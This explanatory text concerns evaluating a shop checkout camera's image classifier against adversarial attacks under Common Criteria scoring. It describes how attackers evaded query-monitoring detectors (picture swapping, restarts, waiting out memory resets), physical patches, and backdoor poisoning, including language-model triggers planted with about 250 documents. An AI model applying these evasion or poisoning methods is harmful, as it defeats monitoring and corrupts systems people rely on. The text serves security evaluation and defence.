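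*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) introduces one of the three, GWAD, which uses the angles between successive changes in the queries. If an attacker adds noise patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same picture, the differences between successive queries are proportional to u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random patterns with thousands of values are nearly perpendicular and equal in length, so the angle between the two differences is about 120 degrees (a cosine of −1/2). The angles for ordinary pictures also average close to 120 degrees, but they vary widely, while an attacker's cluster tightly. From 256 queries, GWAD recognised the attack by Chen and colleagues almost every time.

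Ali and colleagues also tried the plain Square Attack, which was not among the six attacks in GWAD's training data. It succeeded on more than 99% of pictures when colour values could change by 5% of their range, and GWAD flagged under 1% of the queries. That setting allowed more distortion than GWAD's designers had considered acceptable for most pictures. With a limit of 1%, the attack succeeded on about 64% of the pictures while keeping distortion within the designers' limit.

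AdvQDet, another of the three, was harder to evade. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, compares it with earlier queries, and repeats its earlier answer if it finds a close match. It typically detects an attack by the third query. Ali and colleagues evaded it by cutting out the centre of the target picture and placing it inside a different photograph for every query. They optimised only the centre and restored the original border at the end.

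This attack succeeded on 21% of pictures in a single run of 700 queries. Restarting it with new random numbers raised the success rate to 39% after nine restarts and 75.5% after 21. The test with 21 restarts also allowed larger changes to the pictures, so restarts explain only part of the rise. Randomly cropping each picture before the comparison reduced the 75.5% to 49%. In all these tests the attacker could see scores, which a till would not normally display.

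Restarts help because a detector cannot store every query indefinitely. The third detector, QPA, clears its memory every 24 hours. Ali and colleagues describe an attacker who stops when detected, waits for the memory to expire and tries again, perhaps from another account. Storing 100 queries for each of a million users takes about 95 GB, according to the AdvQDet paper, and the detector has to search all of them.

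False alarms also limit these defences. On a set of German traffic signs, AdvQDet wrongly matched 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs with signs of another class at its looser setting, and 73% at its stricter one. Biscuit packets from the same brand may look just as similar. The detector returns the stored answer when it finds a match, so a false match at a till could make it charge an honest customer for the wrong biscuits.

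The strength of a defence that monitors queries depends on how long the operator keeps them, whether it compares them across accounts and shops, and what it does after an alarm. None of this is in the model's weights, which could run on a server that blocks a customer after ten suspicious scans or in an offline camera that answers an unlimited number of queries. A query limit is therefore a property of the deployed service. If the vendor defines the target of evaluation (TOE) as the neural network alone, the limit becomes an assumption about the operational environment, and the evaluator doesn't test it.

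Nor does a limit affect a pure transfer attack, which makes no queries before the final attempt.

### Queries that raise an alarm

A simple budget treats all queries alike, but some may have consequences for the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues consider filters that look for forbidden content, where every picture the filter catches can lead to a suspended account. They propose this measure:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

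Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the filter catches. In tests of existing label-only attacks, the filter would have caught between 50% and 84% of the queries. Many of these came from the search for the boundary, which repeatedly halves an interval and queries the midpoint. About half the time, that point falls on the side that the filter catches.

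An attacker searching for the model's decision boundary can halve the remaining range with each query, or start on the safe side and move in small steps so that only the last query raises an alarm. With 1,000 possible positions, halving takes about ten queries, five of them flagged, while small steps take about 500 on average, with one flagged. If each alarm counts as much as ten harmless queries, halving is better for the attacker, with a total of about 60 against 510 for small steps. If each alarm counts as much as 1,000 harmless queries, small steps are better, with a total of about 1,500 against 5,000.

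Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to reduce flagged queries by factors of 1.5 to 7.3, but for one attack the number of harmless queries rose at least 350-fold. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) presents a compromise that divides the interval according to how heavily a flagged query is weighted relative to a harmless one. When one flagged query counts as much as 1,000 harmless ones, ordinary halving has a weighted query total about 2.5 times that of the paper's search. Across complete attacks, the paper's methods improved on earlier ones by up to 40% in some settings.

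Even the careful attacks may be too conspicuous. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

A content filter raises an alarm when it recognises a picture correctly, but a checkout till that recognises a box of chocolates just shows the right price, and the customer can put the box back. At the till, a successful attack may be what raises the alarm. If the till compares each product with its expected weight, it alerts the assistant when a heavy box of chocolates registers as a light bag of crisps. The vendor therefore has to work out which outcomes raise an alarm at its own tills before using figures from other systems.

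### Visits to the till or a camera at home

Suppose a customer can try ten patches a day without raising suspicion. The till shows only the product and the price. The table compares this customer with someone who owns the same camera and can make one query a second.

| Attack and median queries | Ten tries a day at the till | One query a second at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues (2018), all scores, chosen label: 11,550 | Impossible without scores | 3 hours |
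| Ilyas and colleagues (2018), label only, chosen label: 2.7 million | 740 years | 31 days |
| RayS, tested in 2023, label only, any wrong label: 328 | 1 month | 5 minutes |

The times are only a rough guide. The query counts come from digital pictures with barely visible changes, while a thief can use a conspicuous patch, which might need fewer queries. However, the noise that Ilyas and colleagues added was typically about a quarter of one colour step out of 255, which no ordinary printer could reproduce. Lighting and camera angle also make the answers vary from one scan to the next. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the boundary walk to classifiers with random answers, but the thief would still have to print every variation and present it at the till.

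Buying the camera removes most of these obstacles. Suya and colleagues give a model encrypted inside the attacker's own hardware as the clearest example of unlimited queries. The encryption keeps the weights secret, but the attacker can still query the model. If the attacker can feed in pictures electronically, only the final patch has to be printed. The attacker might also copy the model's behaviour into a surrogate. Suya and colleagues cite a method that does this without any training data, but it needs at least 4 million queries for a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes. At one query a second, that would take about seven weeks, and the attacker would have to do it only once.

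A vendor that relies on a limit of ten tries a day should therefore say whether anyone can buy the camera, new or second-hand, and whether a purchased camera runs the same model as the shop's. If an attacker can buy a camera that runs the same model, the vendor should assume unlimited queries, even if the shop monitors its tills closely.

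## What the attacker can change: inputs, physical objects and training data

An attacker who has worked out how to fool a model still has to get the attack into the real system. A customer can compute a faint pattern of altered pixels, but can't edit the picture that the camera takes at the checkout. The attacker model therefore has to cover what the attacker can change.

### Six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on models that make predictions.

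| Capability | What it means | Attacks that use it | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing data control | Altering the inputs to the trained model | Evasion, backdoor poisoning | A customer sticks a patch on a box |
| Training data control | Adding or altering training samples | Data poisoning | A contractor supplies product pictures |
| Label limit | Supplying samples without choosing their labels | Clean-label poisoning | The contractor takes the pictures, but the vendor's staff label them |
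| Model control | Altering the model's parameters | Model poisoning | A supplier hides a fault in a ready-made network |
| Source code control | Altering the training program or a library it uses | Backdoor poisoning | Someone tampers with an open-source library |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing the answers | Black-box evasion, many privacy attacks | A customer scans items and watches the screen |

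The label limit is really a restriction on an attacker who controls training data.

A backdoor attack trains the model to react to a trigger. Suppose the contractor puts a gold star on some of the chocolates in the training pictures and labels those pictures as crisps. The camera then works normally until a customer sticks a gold star on a box. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, although an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code. Different people can control the training and testing data, so a vendor who considers contractors and customers separately will miss this attack. The attacker model should therefore treat people who may work together as one attacker.

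### Measuring a change to a picture

For evasion, the perturbation set contains every change the attacker may make to an input. Researchers usually define it by limiting the size of the change. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and i a single colour value, the two most common limits are:

L∞: maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

L2: √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ) ≤ ε

An L∞ (L-infinity) limit caps the largest change to any one colour value. An L2 limit caps the overall change, measured as a straight-line distance.

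| Altered picture | Size in L∞ | Size in L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 103, 153, 203, 53 | 3 | 6 |
| 106, 150, 200, 50 | 6 | 6 |
| 150, 150, 200, 50 | 50 | 50 |

An L∞ limit of 4 allows only the first change, while an L2 limit of 6 allows the first two. A claim that a model resists "changes up to 6" is therefore incomplete unless the vendor states the measure and the colour scale.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it within limits like these. Gilmer and colleagues object that such limits are a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change by any of these measures.

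A similar problem arises for the checkout, where any L2 limit that allows a faint change across the whole picture also allows a small, garish patch. Na and colleagues used pictures 1,088 pixels square. Changing every colour value in such a picture by 8 steps out of 255 makes little visible difference, but the change has an L2 size of about 59 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes every value it covers by half the range has an L2 size of about 43.

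An L∞ limit of 8 steps excludes the patch, which changes values by about 128 steps. A camera could therefore resist every change within the limit and still misread a box with a sticker on it. Raising the limit to cover the patch doesn't help, because an attacker could then change every value by half the range. That is enough to turn the whole picture a uniform grey, from which no model could identify the product.

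For patches it makes more sense to limit the area and leave the colours free:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here p is the patch, m is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The perturbation set contains the results for every permitted position, size and pattern.

### From invisible changes to any input at all

Gilmer and colleagues describe five sets of options, or action spaces, that an attacker might have.

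| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirates crop a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | A voicemail contains a hidden command for a voice assistant |
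| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the first two, the attacker must start from an input that somebody else chose. The third and fourth fit a thief at the checkout better, because the thief chooses the item. The chocolates must be in the box, and the shop assistant must not become suspicious. If the shop has no staff, the thief can wrap the whole box in printed paper.

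The thief could also tip the chocolates into an empty crisp bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about the altered stop sign, noting that someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

Real attackers seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing a pattern by optimisation. A vendor's claim that covers only computed patterns would therefore exclude all of these examples.

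### From the printer to the camera

A thief with a printed patch can use conspicuous colours but has little control over what the camera records. The printer can't reproduce every colour, the camera loses fine detail, and the patch looks different as the angle, distance and light change. Attackers prepare for this with a method called expectation over transformation. They choose the patch p that gives the best average result over many random variations t of the scene:

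maximise over p: average over t of P(t(x, p))

P is the model's score for the product the thief wants, and t might tilt the picture, darken it or make the patch smaller.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied patches on vehicle roofs photographed from the air. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce. At the altitude they considered, each image pixel covered 5.6 cm, so a two-metre-wide decal spanned about 36 pixels and any detail finer than a pixel disappeared. Restricting the patch to printable colours did not reliably weaken it. In simulation, the restriction made the attack more successful against three of six models that assign a class to every pixel.

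Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals and detected no effect. However, the experiment could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the printed decals may have worked as well as the simulated ones or not at all.

A patch that works in one photograph may fail in another. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed real scenes from many sides, built three-dimensional reconstructions, and placed a fixed patch in each one. This let them view the patch from any angle and distance and map the conditions under which it succeeded. In seven scenes, they compared the results with photographs of real patches. Success rates in the reconstructions were 99.3% consistent with those in the photographs, against 93.5% for the usual method of pasting a distorted patch onto a flat picture. In close views from the side, the usual method could predict high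 success when the real patch almost never worked.

Yuan and Zhang found that patches often failed outside a narrow range of views across 59 object scenes and 28 street scenes. This limits an attack on a moving car, whose camera views a sign from many positions. The limitation offers less protection at a checkout, where the camera stays still and the customer can turn the box to the best angle.

In their shop experiment, Na and colleagues varied some of these conditions. They filmed real snacks and model fruits from the front and the side, in bright and dark lighting, with patches printed in two sizes. In each set, they tried to make five products register as five others. The average success rate was about 10%, but some targets were consistently vulnerable, while almost every attempt on others failed. When they held a patch of random noise over one snack and one fruit, the detector still identified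 the snack in all but four of 150 frames and the fruit in all but two, so plain obstruction does not explain why the computed patches hid products in most frames.

Commercial products can do much worse. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested production cars by driving them past signs designed with the help of a text-to-image generator. The researchers made ten runs per scenario, moving the car away between runs to clear the sign from its system's memory. In 97% of runs, the car displayed the 5 km/h limit or the children-crossing warning that the researchers wanted. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, so the figure may not hold at night or in rain.

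### What a proof covers

Certified robustness means proving that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's prediction for a given input, instead of testing the model against particular attacks.

A toy model takes two values, computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, and answers "chocolates" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.5) the score is 0.8. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε does the most damage by lowering the first and raising the second, which reduces the score by 5ε. With ε = 0.1 the score can't fall below 0.3, so the answer is certain to remain "chocolates". With ε = 0.2 it can fall to −0.2, so the answer is no longer guaranteed. Formal verification applies similar reasoning to whole networks, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computing and scales poorly.

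The proof shows that no change in the perturbation set succeeds, so it holds regardless of how many queries the attacker makes or what they know, including the weights and the training pictures. As long as the attacker can't replace the model, the scope of the claim depends only on the perturbation set.

Randomised smoothing works for larger networks. The system classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive that answer, then no change with an L2 size below R can alter it:

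R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise strength, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The system estimates p from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance of error.

The 50-by-50-pixel patch had an L2 size of about 43, roughly 75 times this limit. A thief could still use such a patch to buy chocolates at the price of crisps, even if the vendor had a valid proof for the picture of the chocolates. Each certificate also applies to only one picture, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs. The proportion certified in the laboratory is therefore only an estimate of the proportion that could be certified at a till.

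Researchers have also developed certified defences against patches. Na and colleagues note that these need so much computation that a live system may process fewer frames. The defences mostly address attacks that hide an object, and they are less effective against several patches at once. A vendor whose proof covers only one patch has no guarantee against a thief who uses two. Proving a defence against every printed patch under shop lighting would first require a mathematical description of every way the printer, lamps and camera can change the picture.

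### Samples, labels and code

A proof about the finished model's inputs gives no protection against poisoning. For that, the attacker model should describe three kinds of control:

- Control of samples means adding or altering training examples. The description needs a limit on how many.
- Control of labels means choosing the answer that the training program treats as correct. An attacker without it typically needs more samples to plant a backdoor.
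- Control of code means changing the training program itself, including its random number generator or any outside library. A limit on poisoned samples has no effect on this attacker.

Some poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which developers can usually detect. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### Why a percentage is a poor limit for backdoors

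Researchers have often expressed the limit on poisoned samples as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter.

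Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

A claim that a model withstands the poisoning of a fixed percentage of its training text becomes much stronger as the training set grows. Suppose a developer makes this claim for 0.001%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the claim covers about 71 documents. That is fewer than the 100 that failed, so the claim is probably true. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the claim covers about 1,550 documents, six times as many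 as the attack needed, so it is false.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model further to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. However, they tested simple behaviours and did not examine whether a backdoor planted early in training survives later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

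Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) put a white patch on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then further trained a small digit-reading network on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network read only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%.

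The likely reason is that the poisoned pictures alone don't show whether the label 7 goes with the patch or with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, and the clean pictures rule out the shapes. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of the other digits lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the extra data helped only when it included clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4.

Clarke and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a language model to make it answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned, with German answers 58.7% of the time. It did not work when all the examples were poisoned. A tester who poisons far more data than the claim allows, to be on the safe side, may therefore miss a backdoor that works when a smaller share is poisoned. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples,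 about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones.

Percentages are more useful for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text when part of their training data was corrupted. The loss in quality approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and ε is the poisoned share. C and a changed with model size and training stage, so even here the effect of a given poisoned share on one model doesn't carry over to another.

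Suppose a contractor supplies 2% of the checkout camera's training pictures. That is 1,000 pictures out of 50,000, but 10,000 if the collection grows to 500,000. A claim about backdoors should therefore specify the maximum number of pictures the contractor can alter, who labels them, and what else is in the training set. The vendor can't simply adopt 250 as the danger level, because that figure comes from language models trained to produce gibberish.

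A limit of this kind makes it possible to prove that some defences work. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that divide the training data into separate groups and train a model on each. Suppose the vendor trains 50 networks this way and lets them vote. If 40 vote for chocolates and 10 for crisps, the attacker has to change 15 votes to produce a tie. Each added picture can affect only the network trained on its group, provided that it doesn't move other pictures between groups, so 14 added pictures can't change the result, whatever their content or labels. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who controls the code, because that attacker can remove the vote.

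## How Common Criteria calculates attack potential

When an evaluator finds a patch that makes the checkout camera misread a box of chocolates, whether the camera fails its evaluation depends on how much effort the attack takes. The evaluator works out that effort and compares the result with the level the vendor claimed. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB) describes the method in an annex to its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual for evaluators who apply Common Criteria.

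### The five factors

The evaluator chooses one step for each of five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Steps and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
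| Knowledge of the TOE | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first suspicion of a weakness, through the development of the attack, to carrying it out.

Expertise means general skill. A proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient. "Multiple experts" applies only if different steps of the attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

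Knowledge of the TOE means information about the specific product being evaluated, and the points depend on how closely the developer guards that information. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals.

The window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs, measured in time and in copies of the product. It is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult if it exceeds either of the moderate limits. An attack scores zero if the attacker runs no risk of detection and has no trouble getting enough copies. A rating of "none" means the window is too short for the attack, as when finding a key takes two weeks but the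 key changes every week.

Standard equipment includes free downloads and simple attack scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, and CCMB's examples include hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment may need to be specially made, have restricted distribution, or be very expensive.

Evaluators can also use values between the steps. For example, CCMB recommends between zero and three points for knowledge if the developer has altered a publicly available design. A vendor who trains a published network such as YOLO v5 on its own product pictures fits this case.

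The calculation gives no points for motivation, although CCMB describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. According to CCMB, motivation is considered during the evaluation, but the probability of an attack is hard to derive from it. A patch therefore gets the same score whether a thief uses it to avoid paying for a box of chocolates or a television.

### Whether newer editions changed the points

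CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017) uses the same points and totals, but has the calculation in section B.4 instead of B.6. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), laboratories can start evaluations under the 2017 rules until 31 December 2026, but only for products that conform exactly to a protection profile.

ISO also publishes this method, under the number ISO/IEC 18045. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) confirms that the two 2022 versions have the same content. ISO published a new edition in May 2026. Its foreword lists updated terminology and evaluator tasks among the main changes, but no change to the scoring.

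The annex was informative in 2022, meaning it offered guidance, but the 2026 edition makes it normative, meaning it contains requirements.

In the 2022 text, ISO warned that the point values "are not mathematically proven" and might need adjusting for particular technologies. Specialists have drawn up separate tables for some products. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) mentions a project to apply attack potential to deep learning. An evaluator would rate the checkout camera with the generic table unless there was a special table or other instructions from the evaluation authority.

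### From a total to a verdict

The total determines the attack potential required for the attack, and therefore which AVA_VAN levels the product fails.

| Total | Attack potential required | A product that this attack breaks resists at most | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
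| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | None |

A high total favors the vendor because it means the attack is hard. Readers familiar with severity scores, where a high number means a dangerous flaw, can easily mistake a high total for a bad result.

Suppose a former employee takes the network's weights, which the vendor shares only within one team, and uses them to compute a patch in an afternoon. The attack scores 0 for time, 3 for a proficient attacker, 7 for sensitive knowledge, 1 for easy access to the till and 0 for standard equipment, a total of 11. If an outsider could compute an equally good patch in an afternoon from public information, the total would be only 4. Both patches get chocolates charged as crisps, but the employee's counts less against the product because fewer people can carry out an attack that depends on a secret. With the outsider's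 patch, the camera fails at every level, while with the employee's it could still pass at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2.

The names of the levels can also be confusing. An attack with 21 points requires High attack potential, so a product that it defeats resists only attackers with Moderate attack potential. CCMB uses this case as an example of failure at AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to High attack potential. Like the table above, the 2017 edition has a column for the level the product resists, but the 2022 edition omits it.

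### CCMB's worked example

CCMB illustrates the calculation with computer terminals that require a four- to six-digit number. All the digits must differ, and they can't form a run such as 7, 6, 5, 4. If a user chooses only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs.

A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong entry, but its count of failures resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. Guessing correctly takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours.

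A layman can do this with standard equipment and no knowledge of the product, and CCMB gives a total of 1. The point is for elapsed time, since 42 hours is between a day and a week. But CCMB also describes the access as easy, which should add another point. By its own definition, 42 hours of access is too long to be easy and could count as moderate, for a total of 5. The published total is correct only if access is unlimited, which is a reasonable reading because nobody controls who uses the terminals or for how long.

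CCMB then describes the attack potential as "not rated" because a total of 1 is below Basic, although its table assigns 0 to 9 to Basic. The verdict is the same in each case, since any total below 10 fails every level. But if CCMB itself can arrive at 1, 2 or 5 for a simple keypad, evaluators could easily differ by a few points on a neural network, and near a boundary that would change the verdict.

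### What a pass asserts

To reach a verdict, the evaluator lists possible attacks on the product in its intended environment, estimates the attack potential of each, and runs penetration tests where the analysis needs confirmation. The evaluator then checks the total for each successful attack against the table of totals. The product fails if any successful attack has too low a total.

A pass means that the evaluators found no exploitable attack at or below the required level. Such an attack may still exist, so the value of a pass depends on how thoroughly they searched.

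| Level | Must resist | Lowest total a working attack can have | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 10 | Searches public information |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 | Also analyses the product for common types of weakness |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | Also follows up suspicious points in the developer's documents |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | Works through all the design evidence by a planned method |
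| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | Works through all the design evidence by a planned method |

In the 2017 edition, CCMB expects evaluators doing the public search at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 to know what they could learn from security mailing lists and regular bulletins. It doesn't expect them to know particular conference papers or detailed university theses until AVA_VAN.3. Much of the research on fooling neural networks appears at conferences, including the work of Athalye and colleagues on misleading gradients. An evaluator at AVA_VAN.2 could therefore meet the requirements without trying the attack most likely to defeat the camera's defence.

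Several other limits affect what a pass means:

- Evaluators often estimate the effort of the final attack instead of carrying it out in full.
- They may treat an attack as infeasible because of a safeguard outside the product, such as an assistant who watches the tills.
- Two weaknesses that are each hard to exploit may be much easier to exploit together, and CCMB warns that the combination can deserve a lower rating.

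The vendor also uses the points to choose a level before the evaluation starts. CCMB recommends scoring every attack that must not succeed and taking the highest total. If the hardest attack on the vendor's list scores 16, the camera has to resist Moderate attackers, so the vendor needs AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

The vendor can also specify the individual factors, for instance by assuming that attackers are experts with specialised equipment. This brings the rating closer to an attacker model and gives the shop more information than the word "Moderate" alone.

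### "Substantial" and "high" in the European scheme

EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, assigns the assurance level "substantial" to certificates at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 and "high" to those at AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 (European Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/482). The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 associates "substantial" with attackers who have limited skills and resources, and "high" with state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

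A "high" certificate does not necessarily mean that the product resists High attack potential. At AVA_VAN.3, the product only has to resist Enhanced-Basic attack potential, so an attack rated at 14 points may still succeed. At AVA_VAN.5, the product fails if any attack rated below 25 points succeeds. A shop comparing two cameras with "high" certificates should therefore check the AVA_VAN level of each.

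Instead of an AVA_VAN level, vendors often advertise an evaluation assurance level (EAL), a ready-made package of requirements. EAL1 includes AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5. A vendor can add a higher AVA_VAN level to a package, so the EAL gives only the minimum AVA_VAN level.

### Scoring the checkout patch twice

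Suppose an evaluator makes a patch for the checkout camera without access to the model's weights. Over a month, the evaluator photographs the shop's goods, trains a surrogate model, computes the patch and improves it with test prints. The evaluator then needs only a short visit to the till to buy chocolates at the price of crisps. Two evaluators could score this attack as follows.

| Factor | First evaluator | Points | Second evaluator | Points |
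|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month | 4 | One month | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | **Basic** | **8** | **Moderate** | **14** |

The first evaluator can argue that the attack uses published programs that a person who knows how image classifiers fail can run. CCMB notes that freely distributed attack tools can reduce the need for expertise. The network's design is on the internet, and anyone can photograph the goods.

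The second evaluator can reply that the programs did not work as downloaded. Someone had to understand the optimisation well enough to adapt it to the printer, the lighting and the camera's angle, which fits CCMB's description of an expert. The surrogate may also have worked only because the evaluator knew the vendor's training procedure, which the vendor shares with retailers under a non-disclosure agreement.

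The camera fails even AVA_VAN.1 if the patch attack is rated at 8 points, but it could still pass AVA_VAN.3, which EUCC labels "high", if the attack is rated at 14. The disagreement could therefore decide whether the camera gets no certificate or one with the scheme's top label.

Smaller disagreements can also change the result. If the evaluators differ only on expertise, or only on knowledge, the higher total is 11, and the camera can pass at AVA_VAN.2. An evaluator who otherwise accepts the first reading but gives 2 points for knowledge, because the vendor altered a public design, gets a total of 10. That is just above the limit for Basic, so it can also be enough to pass.

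The laboratory could settle part of this argument by asking a proficient person to repeat the attack using only public information, then recording whether the patch still works and how long the attack takes. If it works within a month, the second evaluator's extra points are hard to defend.

### Choices that the wording leaves open for a neural network

A laboratory normally receives documents from the vendor, so it may use confidential information that the attack doesn't need. The score should reflect only what an attacker needs. For a neural network, this is hard to judge without repeating the attack, because a surrogate model with a different design or different training pictures may work almost as well or not at all.

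CCMB grades how secret information is by who has access to it at the developer. The weights may be available only to a few engineers, which suggests a rating of critical (11 points), but every camera the vendor sells contains a copy. Changing the weights' rating from sensitive to critical raises the total for the former employee's patch from 11 to 15, enough for the camera to pass at AVA_VAN.3.

An attack's rating can depend on whether the evaluator counts stolen weights as knowledge or only as effort. Suppose an expert buys a camera, extracts the weights with specialised equipment and computes a patch within two weeks. If the evaluator treats the weights only as something obtained during the attack, the total is 2 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 13, and the camera fails AVA_VAN.3. If the evaluator also counts them as sensitive knowledge, the total is 20, and the camera can pass at AVA_VAN.4. The second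 calculation seems wrong because it counts the difficulty of getting the weights twice, but the generic text doesn't clearly rule it out.

If an attack requires several kinds of knowledge, only the highest value counts. For example, an attack that needs both the weights and the training images gets the same knowledge score as one that needs only the more closely guarded of the two.

The table has no entry for the number of queries an attack needs. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues would typically take about 31 days at one query a second. An evaluator could call this difficult access, worth 10 points, because it takes at least a month. But an attacker who owns the camera and works at home runs no risk of detection, so the access could also count as unlimited and score 0. The second reading fits CCMB's definition better, though it means the vendor gets no credit in this factor for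 a model that takes millions of queries to fool.

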